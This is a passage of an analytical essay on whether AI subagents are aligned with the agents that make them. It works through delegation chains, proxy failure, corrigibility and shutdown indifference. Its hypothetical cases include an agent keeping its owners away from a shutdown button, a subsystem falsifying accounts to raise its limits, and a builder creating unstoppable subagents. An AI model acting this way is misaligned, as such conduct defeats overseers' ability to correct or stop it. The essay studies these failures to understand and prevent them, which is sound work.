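The example is also weaker than it looks, because nobody gave natural selection an objective. Demski and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that one can think of evolution as optimizing many things, or as no optimizer at all, and Hubinger and colleagues don't expect their version of the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". To say that people are unaligned with natural selection, we first have to choose a description of what it selects for. Even if we choose reproduction, people haven't failed at it so far, since there are more than eight billion of them, so the mismatch is mainly in what they want.

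### How small disagreements add up

Korinek and Balwit describe a goal as a ranking of outcomes, which lets us count disagreements. Suppose the charity can choose between three halls. Hall *a* is central and costs £3,000, hall *b* is older and costs £2,000, and hall *c* is out of town and costs £2,500. The charity, which stands in for an AI's designers, cares most about its guests' comfort and ranks the halls *a* > *b* > *c*. The assistant gives more weight to price and ranks them *b* > *a* > *c*. The hall-finder looks only at price, so it ranks them *b* > *c* > *a*.

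| Choice | Charity | Assistant | Hall-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| *a* or *c* | *a* | *a* | *c* |
| *b* or *c* | *b* | *b* | *b* |

The charity and the assistant agree on two of the three comparisons. So do the assistant and the hall-finder. But the charity and the hall-finder agree on only one. If agreeing on two out of three is enough to count as aligned, the assistant is aligned with the charity and the hall-finder is aligned with the assistant, but the hall-finder isn't aligned with the charity. Alignment is certain to carry down the chain only if it means agreeing on everything. (Something similar can happen with the parts of a person: Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a desire for sleep that conflicts with a group's wish for productivity, even though the person fits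 in well.)

The assistant might not notice the problem for a long time, because when all three halls are free, the hall-finder returns *b*, which the assistant would also choose. If *b* is fully booked, the assistant and the charity would both choose *a*, but the hall-finder returns *c*, the charity's last choice.

If the hall-finder starts a helper of its own that ranks the halls *c* > *b* > *a*, the helper agrees with the hall-finder on two comparisons out of three and with the charity on none. Longer rankings allow the same reversal in smaller steps. With ten halls there are 45 comparisons, so each agent in a chain could agree with the one before it on 44 of them, or almost 98%, and the ranking could still be completely reversed after 45 steps. This is the worst case, and disagreements can also cancel out. If the hall-finder ranked the halls *a* > *b* > *c*, it would agree with the charity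 more than the assistant does.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler model, in which each act of delegation loses a fixed share ε of what the original party intended. After *k* steps the total loss is

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

If each step loses 3%, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and the actual loss can be larger than the formula gives. In the hall example, each step keeps two thirds of the comparisons, so the formula gives 44% intact after two steps and 30% after three. The actual figures are 33% and zero, because each step happened to reverse a comparison that was still intact.

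This helps to explain why Korinek and Balwit set strict conditions for what they call social alignment "by extension", in which society imposes norms on the operator and relies on the operator to pass them on to the AI system. This is enough only if the operator is perfectly aligned with society's norms and the system is perfectly aligned with the operator. Otherwise, they want society to impose some norms directly on the system. The charity could likewise tell the hall-finder itself never to return a hall that wheelchair users can't enter, so that the rule would hold even if the assistant didn't pass it on.

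But perfect alignment is often unnecessary. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes delegating every possible decision from delegating only decisions of a particular kind. When the parties' values differ, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating one kind can make sense even with moderate misalignment if the agent has enough extra knowledge or ability to compensate. If the charity only ever has to choose between *b* and *c*, the hall-finder's ranking does no harm, and delegating the choice saves someone a morning of phone calls.

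### Which people, and on which issue

So far the charity has had a single ranking, but its members may well disagree. If they vote on the halls two at a time, a majority may prefer *a* to *b*, another majority *b* to *c*, and a third *c* to *a*. Then there is no ranking for the hall-finder to match. Korinek and Balwit therefore use only the comparisons on which a group broadly agrees. A system violates social alignment if it goes against one of these. Where the group is divided, the system can't violate social alignment, although whatever it does will probably annoy some people.

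Larger groups usually agree on less. It may therefore be easier to be aligned with humanity than with a tennis club, because humanity has fewer agreed comparisons to violate. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations in fierce competition. One corporation's AI can take customers from the other, and hurt the other's workers and shareholders, without being misaligned with society, because society allows competition.

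LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, puts more weight on who gets left out. A system can perform almost perfectly and be open about how it works but still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. When police forces use software trained on biased arrest records, the communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix also holds that a system with a perfectly specified objective can be unaligned because nobody can monitor its outputs effectively. This seems to stretch the word "unaligned" too far. A hall-finder doesn't become unaligned when the assistant stops reading its reports, though the assistant can no longer tell whether it is aligned.

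Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment for a particular population on a particular issue. In the simplest version, it is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. A fuller version also considers how much they care. Each pair gets a conflict value *c* between 0 and 1, and each member gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how important the issue is to them. A pair's score is

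*c* × √(*w*₁*w*₂),

and the population's score is the average over all pairs.

Kierans and colleagues also consider a shop whose recommender system tries to get customers to spend as much as possible at checkout. For groceries, they set the conflict between each pair of customer, retailer and recommender at 0.1, and the population scores 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, so the conflict is 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.3 between retailer and recommender, and 0.9 between customer and recommender. The population's score rises to 0.42. These values were chosen to illustrate the method, but as with the halls, the recommender conflicts much more with the customer than with the retailer it works for.

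The score also depends heavily on whom we include. With the weights that Kierans and colleagues use, the recommender looks mostly aligned on household goods when grouped only with the retailer (a score of 0.25) and mostly misaligned when grouped only with the customer (0.70).

Averaging over pairs means that adding copies of an agent can lower the score, because the copies never conflict with each other. If the shop runs ten copies of the recommender instead of one, there are 66 pairs, and 45 of them have no conflict. The score for household goods falls from 0.42 to 0.15, even though the customer still buys a box of clearance Christmas decorations.

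## Whether a different goal makes a subagent unaligned

The hall-finder and Mark's recommender both have narrower goals than the agents they serve, and a narrow goal is much of what makes a subagent useful. If any difference in goal makes a subagent unaligned, then nearly every useful subagent is unaligned, and the term is hardly useful as a warning.

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a stair-designer's goal has to be smaller than the house-builder's, or splitting up the task achieves nothing. But it also has to "point back" to the house-builder's goal, so that the stairs suit the house. These requirements are in tension, because a smaller goal leaves things out and the stair-designer has no reason of its own to look after them.

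Demski and Garrabrant think this may be manageable when people design the whole subsystem, or when an AI sets the subgoal explicitly. They worry more about subsystems that an agent finds by searching, after it has split a problem as far as it can and has to resort to trial and error. An agent that searches for a way to make pizza might find a subsystem that enjoys kneading dough, which helps with making pizza only up to a point. The stairs example is easier, but even there it isn't obvious when the subsystem is unaligned.

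### Four tests

Under the **same-goal test**, a subagent is unaligned if its goal differs at all from the main agent's. Demski and Garrabrant use this test in their story about saving the world, where the trouble starts because the agent and its money-making subagent "have different goals". Ana also used it when she counted 100 unaligned hall-finders in 100 conferences.

By the **loss test**, a subagent is unaligned if the main agent does worse by its own goal because of what the subagent wants. Economists call this shortfall agency loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use "misalignment" for any gap between a robot's objective and its designer's, but they set out to find when that gap leaves the designer worse off. The loss has to come from what the subagent wants, so the driver who promised to stay off the country road doesn't have an unaligned later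 self by this test. She lost a point, but her later self wanted exactly what she wanted.

By the **growth test**, a subagent is unaligned if making it much more powerful would make the main agent do worse. The test comes from what Demski and Garrabrant call robustness to relative scale, which means a design doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. They give this robustness as a reason not to start subagents that want different things, and add that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts.

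By the **intent test**, a subagent is unaligned if it is trying to work against the main agent. The focus on trying comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that definition, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make him better at his job without making him more aligned. Christiano's standard is stricter than the intent test, because an agent that is trying neither to help nor to hinder passes the test but doesn't meet his definition of aligned. He admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise", because it's unclear what an AI system is trying to do, and even less clear what people want.

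### Nineteen or ten

Suppose the builder has 100 units of money, spends *s* of them on stairs and the rest on rooms, and values the finished house at

min(*s*, 10) + (100 − *s*)/10.

Each of the first 10 units spent on stairs adds 1 to the value. After that the house has all the stairs it needs, so further units add nothing. Each unit spent on rooms adds 0.1.

| Spent on stairs | Value of stairs | Value of rooms | Total |
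|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The builder delegates the stairs to a subsystem whose goal is to make *s* as large as it can. If the subsystem can spend at most 10 units, it spends all 10 and the house is worth 19, the best possible. If it has the same goal but controls all 100 units, it spends all 100, and the builder ends up with a huge staircase and no rooms, worth 10.

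| | Subsystem can spend 10 | Subsystem can spend 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-goal test | Unaligned | Unaligned |
| Loss test | Not unaligned | Unaligned |
| Growth test | Unaligned | Unaligned |
| Intent test | Not unaligned | Not unaligned |

Some of these verdicts depend on details that the tests leave open. For the loss test, we have to choose what to compare the builder's outcome with. The test is about what the subagent wants, so the fairer comparison is with a subsystem that has the same powers and shares the builder's goal. Such a subsystem would stop at 10 units however much it could spend. If the stair-maximizer can spend *c* units, where *c* is at least 10, the builder loses (*c* − 10)/10, which is 0 at 10 units, 1 at 20 and 9 at 100. If we instead compared the outcome with never starting the subsystem, one could argue that the subsystem with 100 units did no harm, since a house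 with no stairs is also worth 10.

Taken literally, the growth test doesn't count the subsystem that already has all 100 units as unaligned, because it has no more harm left to do. It makes more sense to count power that the subagent already has. The kind of power that grows also matters. If the subsystem becomes twice as good at building stairs but can still use only 10 units, the house is worth 19 as before. The builder could now get a house worth 19.5, since 5 units would be enough for all the stairs it needs. The danger is that a more capable subsystem might find a way to raise its limit, and a stair-maximizer would have good reason to try.

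The growth test can also classify a subagent with the right goal as unaligned. Suppose a subsystem wants exactly what the builder wants, but wrongly believes that stairs stay useful up to 50 units. With a limit of 10 units, it does no harm. With a limit of 100, it spends 50 on stairs, and the house is worth 15. The builder would do worse if this subsystem became more powerful, so the growth test counts it as unaligned, though the other three tests don't.

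As for intent, the stair-maximizer bears the builder no ill will. It would spend the money on stairs whoever the money belonged to. By Christiano's definition it isn't aligned either, because it isn't trying to do what the builder wants. If it falsified the accounts to get its limit raised, it would be working against the builder, and the intent test would then make it unaligned, although it would still want only stairs. (None of the four tests asks whether a subagent has safeguards, such as accepting shutdown, which it might lack even if its goal is right.)

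### Limits on a subgoal

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. Shah gave the example that when he writes a blog post, he aims only to write a good post and doesn't think about how it serves his larger goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. He suggested that this may be because such a strategy would be new to him, so he would first judge it by his overall goals, or because the subgoal has a built-in time limit.

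The limit of 10 units is a restriction of this kind, and it works perfectly because the builder knew where to set it. With a limit of 5 units the house is worth 14.5, and with a limit of 20 it is worth 18. Each unit too few lowers the value by 0.9, while each unit too many lowers it by only 0.1, so a builder who isn't sure should set the limit high. That depends on the numbers, though. If too many stairs made the house fall down, it would be better to set the limit low.

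Limiting a subagent to normal strategies is harder to make precise. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one method, quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a range of actions that it trusts on the whole. If its estimates for the trusted actions are wrong by at most *c* on average, it will overrate its pick by at most *c*/*f* on average. Suppose the builder's estimates for ordinary staircases are wrong by 0.1 on average. If the subsystem picks from the top tenth, it overrates the staircase by at most 1 on average. If it picks from the top hundredth, the bound rises to 10, which is more than half the value of the best house. Picking from a smaller fraction therefore seems to improve the results while weakening the guarantee, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that the eventual failure may be sudden. They also don't know where the trusted range would come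 from.

Limits like Shah's can make a subagent safe by the loss test without changing its goal, so it is still just as unaligned by the same-goal test. Its status under the growth test depends on whether the limit would survive the subagent's growth. A time limit that the subagent follows because it has no interest in the future is more likely to survive than one that someone else has to enforce.

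### Ordinary proxy failure

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked whether "subsystem alignment" covers every case in which a part optimizes for the wrong measure, or only those in which the part is intelligent. Engineers often deal with parts that optimize for the wrong measure. Nostalgebraist builds machine-learning models and finds it easy to limit the trouble they cause, because each model controls only its own output. One model only chooses which of a set of items to show a user. Nostalgebraist thought "not much could go wrong" if it were replaced with a superhuman AI limited to the same kind of output.

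Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure that tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once we optimize for it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team somewhat worse than the players' heights suggest, because height and skill are only loosely related. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Hard optimization can also push beyond the range in which the measure tracked what we want. Finally, another agent may manipulate the measure. Demski and Garrabrant expect the last two failures to appear only at higher levels of optimization.

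The stairs go wrong because the subsystem keeps spending on them past the useful range. Up to 10 units, each unit spent on stairs adds 0.9 to the house's value, so a builder who had only built modest staircases would see no flaw in the measure. Exceeding that range doesn't take intelligence. A jammed machine that kept making stairs until the money ran out would leave the same house, worth 10. To that extent nostalgebraist is right, and the calculation shows nothing an engineer wouldn't already know.

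The commenter Davidmanheim replied that if nobody can give the subsystem the whole objective, the objective it has will be incomplete no matter how intelligent it is. We can correct for the basketball coach's mistake with statistics, but only if we have defined what we want, and mistakes about causes persist until somebody identifies the causes correctly. Davidmanheim considered manipulation much worse still.

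This reply is right about where the error comes from, but the subsystem's intelligence affects how much harm the error does. A jammed machine can't get around a spending limit, but an intelligent subsystem might. Nostalgebraist also seems to trust narrow outputs too generally. Mark's recommender polarized people even though it only chose what to show them. The harm depends on what the items are and how many people see them, so a superhuman AI choosing among pictures of lamps for one customer could do much less harm than one choosing the news for a country. If a part's output is small enough, the part could have almost any goal without the main agent losing much.

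### A part that wants only the truth

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with two subsystems, one that forms beliefs and one that acts on them, to show that if the acting subsystem gets too strong, it may fool the belief-forming one into reporting that all is well. Shah thinks this happens because the belief-forming subsystem can't see the agent's actions. If it could, it would be much more able to notice the trick. Demski and Garrabrant mention in a footnote that the belief-forming subsystem might also get too strong, and a commenter asked how that could possibly be bad.

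Garrabrant answered with an extreme case in which the belief-forming part is itself a superintelligent agent that controls the whole agent's map of the world and wants the map to be accurate. This part might make the map slightly wrong for a while, in a way that leads the rest of the agent to give it more control. It could then use that control to "destroy all the surprising things," which would make the world easier to predict.

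Nobody would deliberately build a part with this goal, he said. A more realistic goal would be to make the map better than other maps of the same kind, or better than any slightly altered version of itself. But on a small scale, a part with that goal behaves the same way as a part whose goal is an accurate map at any cost, so a search for the first could find the second. Still, he called the scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to do something random than to pursue its programmers' stated goal so faithfully.

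Davidmanheim offered examples that don't require a superintelligence. A self-driving car may be unsure whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour would injure or kill, but it shouldn't hit one to find out. A medical AI shouldn't keep giving patients a doubtful treatment just to become certain of its effects. In both cases, the search for truth conflicts with the purpose it was meant to serve.

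By the growth test, a subagent that wants only true beliefs is unaligned, even though that is about as harmless a subgoal as anyone could choose. The same is probably true of nearly any narrow goal if the subagent becomes powerful enough. So the growth test needs a limit on how much growth to consider, or some estimate of how likely that growth is. An agent whose memory is a filing system with no ability to plan doesn't need to worry about what that system would do if it became powerful.

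### Good systems without a stated goal

Christiano questions whether the parts of a system need to share a goal. His *On heterogeneous objectives* answers a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that someone who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do it safely with two or more.

One of Christiano's examples is a generative adversarial network, a program with two parts that train against each other. For example, one part makes fake pictures and the other tries to tell them from real ones. In theory, if each does the best it can against the other's best, the fakes will be statistically indistinguishable from the real pictures. Actual networks don't get that far, and the neatest description Christiano has of what one does is that it makes samples it can't itself tell from real ones. Neither part has the goal of making realistic pictures, and neither does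 the network as a whole. He also describes self-driving cars built without a precise definition of good driving. One component handles vision, another controls the car and another plans the route. Programmers train each for its own objective, and good driving is whatever results when they all work.

The programmers do this because they can't optimize directly for what they want. Training requires feedback in a particular form, and nobody can give feedback on "driving well" in that form. Christiano points out that people build most complicated things this way, including operating systems and search engines. When they check such a system formally, they usually prove that it has certain important properties, not that it serves its users as well as possible.

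The same-goal test applies here only if we compare the parts with what the programmers had in mind. The intent test gives the odd result that the two parts of the picture-maker are unaligned with each other but not with the programmers, because the picture-maker works by having them try to defeat each other. By the growth test, either part might be unaligned even if its goal is not at fault, since Demski and Garrabrant note that training can fail if one part gets too strong and the other no longer receives a useful signal.

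Christiano takes more seriously the worry that parts with different goals will compromise. Suppose a designer trains one part to pursue A and another to pursue B, and relies on the conflict between them to produce something else. If the parts can affect each other, they may achieve more of both A and B by compromising than by staying in conflict. The system will then pursue some mixture of A and B, whatever the designer intended. On this view, blocking one way of reaching a compromise adds little safety, because the parts still have a reason to find another.

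He replies that this assumes a kind of optimization that the usual training method doesn't perform. Suppose a part receives an input *B* and returns an output *f*(*B*), and a loss ℓ measures how bad the output is for that input. Stochastic gradient descent makes a small change to *f* that would have lowered the loss on the input the part received. The part's earlier outputs may have helped bring that input about, but training treats the input as fixed. The part therefore gets no credit for making its own inputs easier or for helping another part.

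For some problems there is a guarantee. If *f*ᵢ is the part as it stands in round *i*, and *f*′ is any fixed alternative, then after *n* rounds

Σ ℓ(*f*ᵢ(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(*f*′(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) + *R*(*n*),

where *R*(*n*), called the regret, grows more slowly than *n*. If the regret were √*n*, the part would do worse than the best alternative by at most 0.1 a round over 100 rounds, and by at most 0.01 a round over 10,000. Now suppose the part keeps doing its own job badly for the sake of a compromise. Some alternative would have done the job properly on exactly the same inputs and had a lower loss every time. Over enough rounds the total difference would exceed the regret, which the guarantee rules out.

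The guarantee holds only for convex problems, in which going steadily downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a large neural network isn't one, and Christiano acknowledges that it might produce a model that is itself an optimizer and seeks compromises of its own. He also restricts the argument to parts that aim at some immediate objective. He shares the worry about agents with conflicting long-term goals, and would expect them to pursue some combination of what each wants. That restriction matters more now that developers reward AI agents for the outcome of long tasks. Within such a task, an early action does get credit for making later steps easier, so the argument is much less reassuring there than for a component that labels photographs.

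### The chefs and the cake

Christiano's parts are safe because they don't look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that a part that does look ahead may also be safe if it understands what its goal is for.

Suppose a baker cares only about making a chocolate cake, and wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. The baker has no cocoa and has to go out for some. The baker would mind if the oven melted during the trip, or if the eggs got smashed in the rush to the door, because the cake still needs them. The baker wants the cake for its own sake (a terminal goal) and the cocoa only for the cake (an instrumental goal). The instrumental goal has unstated limits, since it rules out getting the cocoa in any way that would make the other steps much harder.

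The limits go further in a restaurant. A chef who wants only the restaurant's success has reason to look after all the tools and ingredients, because the chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow. Other chefs will also need to find the eggs, so the chef puts them back where the others expect them or tells the others where they are. Wentworth and Lorell think that much of what people want from a safe AI, such as being predictable and keeping out of others' way, follows from having instrumental goals. They suggest that it might even be possible to build an AI with no terminal goal.

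By this standard, the stair-maximizer's trouble is that it treats an instrumental goal as a terminal one. It wants stairs as the baker wants the cake. One commenter suggested how an agent could build in the missing limits without giving every part the whole goal: it could charge its parts for what they use, as though they were buying from each other in a market. For the builder this works well. A unit spent on stairs takes 0.1 away from the rooms, so the builder tells the subsystem to maximize

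min(*s*, 10) − *s*/10.

The subsystem now spends 10 units even if it controls all 100, and it doesn't need information about what a room is. The new goal is the builder's goal minus 10, so it ranks every choice of *s* the same way, and the subsystem isn't unaligned by any of the four tests. The new goal is smaller than the builder's goal and also refers to it.

But the builder had to know both the price and the point at which stairs stop being useful. Without the price, the subsystem's goal would be min(*s*, 10), and spending 10 units would score the same as spending 100. If the builder included the price but forgot the limit on useful stairs, the goal would be *s* − *s*/10, and the subsystem would spend everything. Prices also go out of date. They work best for an agent that already understands how its subgoals affect each other, and Demski and Garrabrant were worried about agents that don't.

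One objection in the essay's comments is that the chefs are considerate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, so the example doesn't show that a subagent would respect anyone with other aims. Wentworth and Lorell say that a chef might happily inconvenience a taxi driver in another city, though they hope that a chef who protects widely useful things, such as money and clean plates, would mostly keep out of everyone's way. One commenter remarked that a chef's limits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another pointed out that respect for other subgoals can conflict with the main goal. For example, a head chef who closes the restaurant for a necessary renovation serves the restaurant but makes it impossible for the other chefs to cook. A third thought that fixed limits are usually either too brittle to work or so strict that an agent can't do anything, and preferred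 an agent that stops and asks.

The argument describes what a subagent would want if its goal really were instrumental. That gives an agent a good reason to want such subagents, but it doesn't show that the agent will get them. While there is still cocoa to fetch, the agent may not be able to tell whether a subagent's goal is really instrumental.

### What a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, leaving anything out of a goal eventually does unlimited damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features compete for resources, so once the resources are fully used, more of one means less of another. The robot keeps improving the world by the standard of its own goal, which always favours more of the features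 it includes. If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the robot could have reduced it further to gain more of a feature in its goal.

That needn't be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, which here means that none of them is extremely far away.) Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually brings the person below any level of value we name, however the person chose the features to mention and however the robot optimizes.

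The condition on the world is met, for example, if the benefits and costs of the features are additive, adding more of a feature always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources approaches zero as the amount of the feature grows. A fortieth bathroom, for instance, adds much less value than the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The value is highest, at 20, when each is 5. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. If none of the four can fall below zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and the other two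 fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers lose almost a third of the value, but their loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall any further.

The same is true of the stairs, though they don't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that more stairs are always worth at least something. The subsystem's goal omits the rooms, and the worst it can do is leave none, a loss of 9. If it could also borrow money in the builder's name, and debts counted at the same rate as rooms, the loss would have no limit. The builder's total would be 0 after the subsystem had spent 200 units, and −90 after 1,100. Most warnings about unaligned subagents assume something like the power to borrow, so it is worth checking whether each subagent has it.

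Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the theorem's result. If the robot can keep the omitted features exactly as they are, any improvement by its goal is a real improvement. For the builder, this means setting aside 90 units for rooms. This is hard to do for features that nobody has thought of. The person can also keep updating the robot's goal so that it always includes what matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world too quickly between updates or interfere with the person's ability to make them. A builder who checks the stairs after every 5 units will stop at 10 and get 19. One who checks after every 7 will stop at 14 and get 18.6, which is still very good given that its goal covers only stairs.

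Where the theorem applies, the same-goal, loss and growth tests agree about incomplete goals in the long run, because any omission leads to a loss once the subagent has optimized for long enough. But the theorem only covers goals that leave something out altogether, so it doesn't apply to a subagent that cares about everything the main agent cares about in slightly different proportions.

### When a small difference matters

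Thorstad describes an agent that values green tea a little too highly. This agent is misaligned if alignment requires having the same goal, but the difference has little consequence. Thorstad also considers stronger kinds of misalignment, including rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

A small difference between the subsystem's goal and the builder's can do no harm or a lot of harm. Suppose the subsystem now shares the builder's goal, except that it gets a little extra satisfaction, *k*, from every unit spent on stairs. Beyond 10 units, it loses 0.1 from rooms and gains *k* for each further unit it spends on stairs, so it keeps spending on them only if *k* is more than 0.1. If *k* is 0.05, it stops at 10 units even when it controls all 100, and the builder gets 19. The subsystem is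 unaligned by the same-goal test, but the builder loses nothing, and still wouldn't if the subsystem had more money. If *k* is 0.15, the subsystem spends all 100 units on stairs and the builder gets 10, the same as with a subsystem that places no value on rooms.

The change is abrupt because every unit spent on rooms is worth the same. If the first few rooms were worth much more than the rest, as they are in most houses, the subsystem with the larger *k* would keep those and give up only the others. So Thorstad is right that a slight difference in values needn't matter, but how slight it has to be depends on what the subagent can trade away. It may also be hard to find out in advance whether a difference is slight enough, because as long as neither subsystem can spend more than 10 units, both spend exactly 10 and the builder gets 19 from each.

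## Subagents that share the goal but not the safeguards

A subagent can have exactly the same goal as its maker and still be dangerous, because something other than the goal may have made its maker safe. Suppose the house-builder is an AI that stops whenever its owners press a button. It writes software to drive a digger and gives the software the same goal, to build a good house. The owners then learn that the planned foundations cross a gas pipe, and they press the button. The builder stops, but the digger keeps digging because its plans don't show the pipe and its software has no stop code.

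By the same-goal test, the digger is fully aligned with the builder. But it has also inherited the builder's mistake, without the safeguard that would let people correct that mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and treats shutdown as a crude kind of correction. The paper assumes that programmers' first description of what they want may be wrong, and if it is, a faithful copy will be wrong too. It requires, among other things, that a corrigible agent build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

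### Why the safeguard stays behind

A person who refuses on principle to eat meat may still cook it for guests, while someone who wants fewer animals killed has a reason not to. Philosophers call the first aim agent-relative, because it matters who eats the meat, and the second agent-neutral.

The builder's goal is agent-neutral, since the house is equally good whoever digs the foundations. The builder therefore has a reason to give that goal to any subagent it makes. But "I accept shutdown" is agent-relative, so the builder complies fully by stopping when told, even if the subagent keeps digging. Likewise, "I use few resources" doesn't limit what the subagent uses. Limits on side effects can fail for the same reason.

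*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an extreme case, an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. The idea is that a weak AI won't be able to reach its off switch and will settle for doing useful work, while a dangerously capable one will switch itself off. But Conitzer notes that even this AI might first release other powerful AI systems, for example to make sure that its shutdown had worked. He therefore also wants the shutdown to be quick, and suggests putting the switch just outside a deliberately weak enclosure, where any dangerously capable AI could reach it immediately.

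We could make the safeguard agent-neutral by giving the builder the goal that every AI stops when told. The digger would then inherit that goal, but the builder would also have a reason to interfere with other people's AIs. A more modest rule is "I don't make or help anything that won't stop when told", which restricts only the builder but covers what it makes. *Claude's Constitution* seems to take a similar approach. It asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI", which covers oversight of other AIs as well as Claude.

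The digger needs the modest rule as well. If it accepted shutdown but had no rule about what it makes, it could build an unstoppable digger.

### A builder that won't pay for stop code

A builder may not make the digger stoppable, even if its instructions mention the digger. Soares and colleagues show how this happens when an agent is made indifferent to its shutdown button.

Let *a* be what the builder does before anyone has a chance to press the button. *U*ₙ scores the house, and *U*ₛ scores how safely everything stops. If nobody presses the button, the builder's score is *U*ₙ. If somebody does, its score is *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

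*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*]

and E stands for the average the builder expects. The correction *f* makes the two cases equally good, so that the builder has no reason to prevent or provoke a press.

Suppose that writing stop code for the digger takes time and so makes the house worse by 1, and that a digger that ignores the button scores −1,000 for safety.

| Digger software | Score if not pressed | Safety score if pressed | Correction | Corrected score if pressed |
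|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when told | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Doesn't stop | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The builder expects 100 from the unstoppable software and 99 from the software with stop code, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the builder saves and however much harm the digger does. Before the button matters, the builder acts as though it were certain that nobody would press it, so it has no reason to include the stop code.

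Without the correction, the builder would write the stop code. If there is a 10% chance of someone pressing the button, software with the stop code is worth 89.1 on average and software without it is worth −10. But the builder would then get 99 if nobody pressed the button and 0 if somebody did, so it would have a strong incentive to keep its owners away from the button. The correction removes this incentive, but it also removes the builder's reason to write the stop code.

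*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports a similar result from a simulated car factory. For the same cost, an agent could add an assembly line run by a subagent that would stop on a signal or one run by a subagent that wouldn't. An ordinary agent avoided the unstoppable line because it considered what would happen after the stop button was pressed. An agent with a correction for indifference had no preference between the two lines. A more elaborate design also avoided the unstoppable line, but gained a weak incentive to lobby.

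It isn't obvious how much the builder should give up for stop code, and Soares and colleagues leave the question open. They do reject "at all costs", because an agent that took it literally might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Whether a specialist needs every safeguard

Arbital lists four conditions, any one of which would guard against daemons. One is that an AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. For example, suppose the original AI has a low impact, works on limited tasks, lets people abort it and avoids optimizing too hard. Its subagents should also have a low impact and work only on the current task. The same shutdown button should abort them, and they shouldn't optimize too hard "in conjunction with the original AI".

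Copying a safeguard to every subagent isn't always enough. It works for a shutdown button, because ten agents that each obey the button will all stop when it is pressed. But if the builder may use 100 units of electricity a day and makes nine helpers with the same limit, the ten of them may use 1,000, so a limit on the total has to be divided among them.

Taken literally, this condition is too strong for a specialist. A stair-designer with all of the builder's goals is a second house-builder, which is what Demski and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Identical safeguards don't always suit a specialist either. A program that adds up the cost of timber can't resist shutdown, so nobody needs to train it to accept shutdown. A part that holds up a crane's load probably shouldn't let go as soon as someone presses the shutdown button, and Soares and colleagues mention that stopping heavy machinery immediately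 could endanger people nearby. Other specialists need tighter limits than their makers. For example, the charity's assistant has to be able to pay for a hall, but the hall-finder it makes only has to find one.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries. A subagent can have all of these without caring about everything its maker cares about. So a better condition might be that each specialist subagent has a narrower goal, plus whatever safeguards are needed to keep the whole system within the limits its overseers have set. This condition is less demanding for each subagent than Arbital's, but harder to check, because it depends on what the subagents do together.

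### Helpers that are copies

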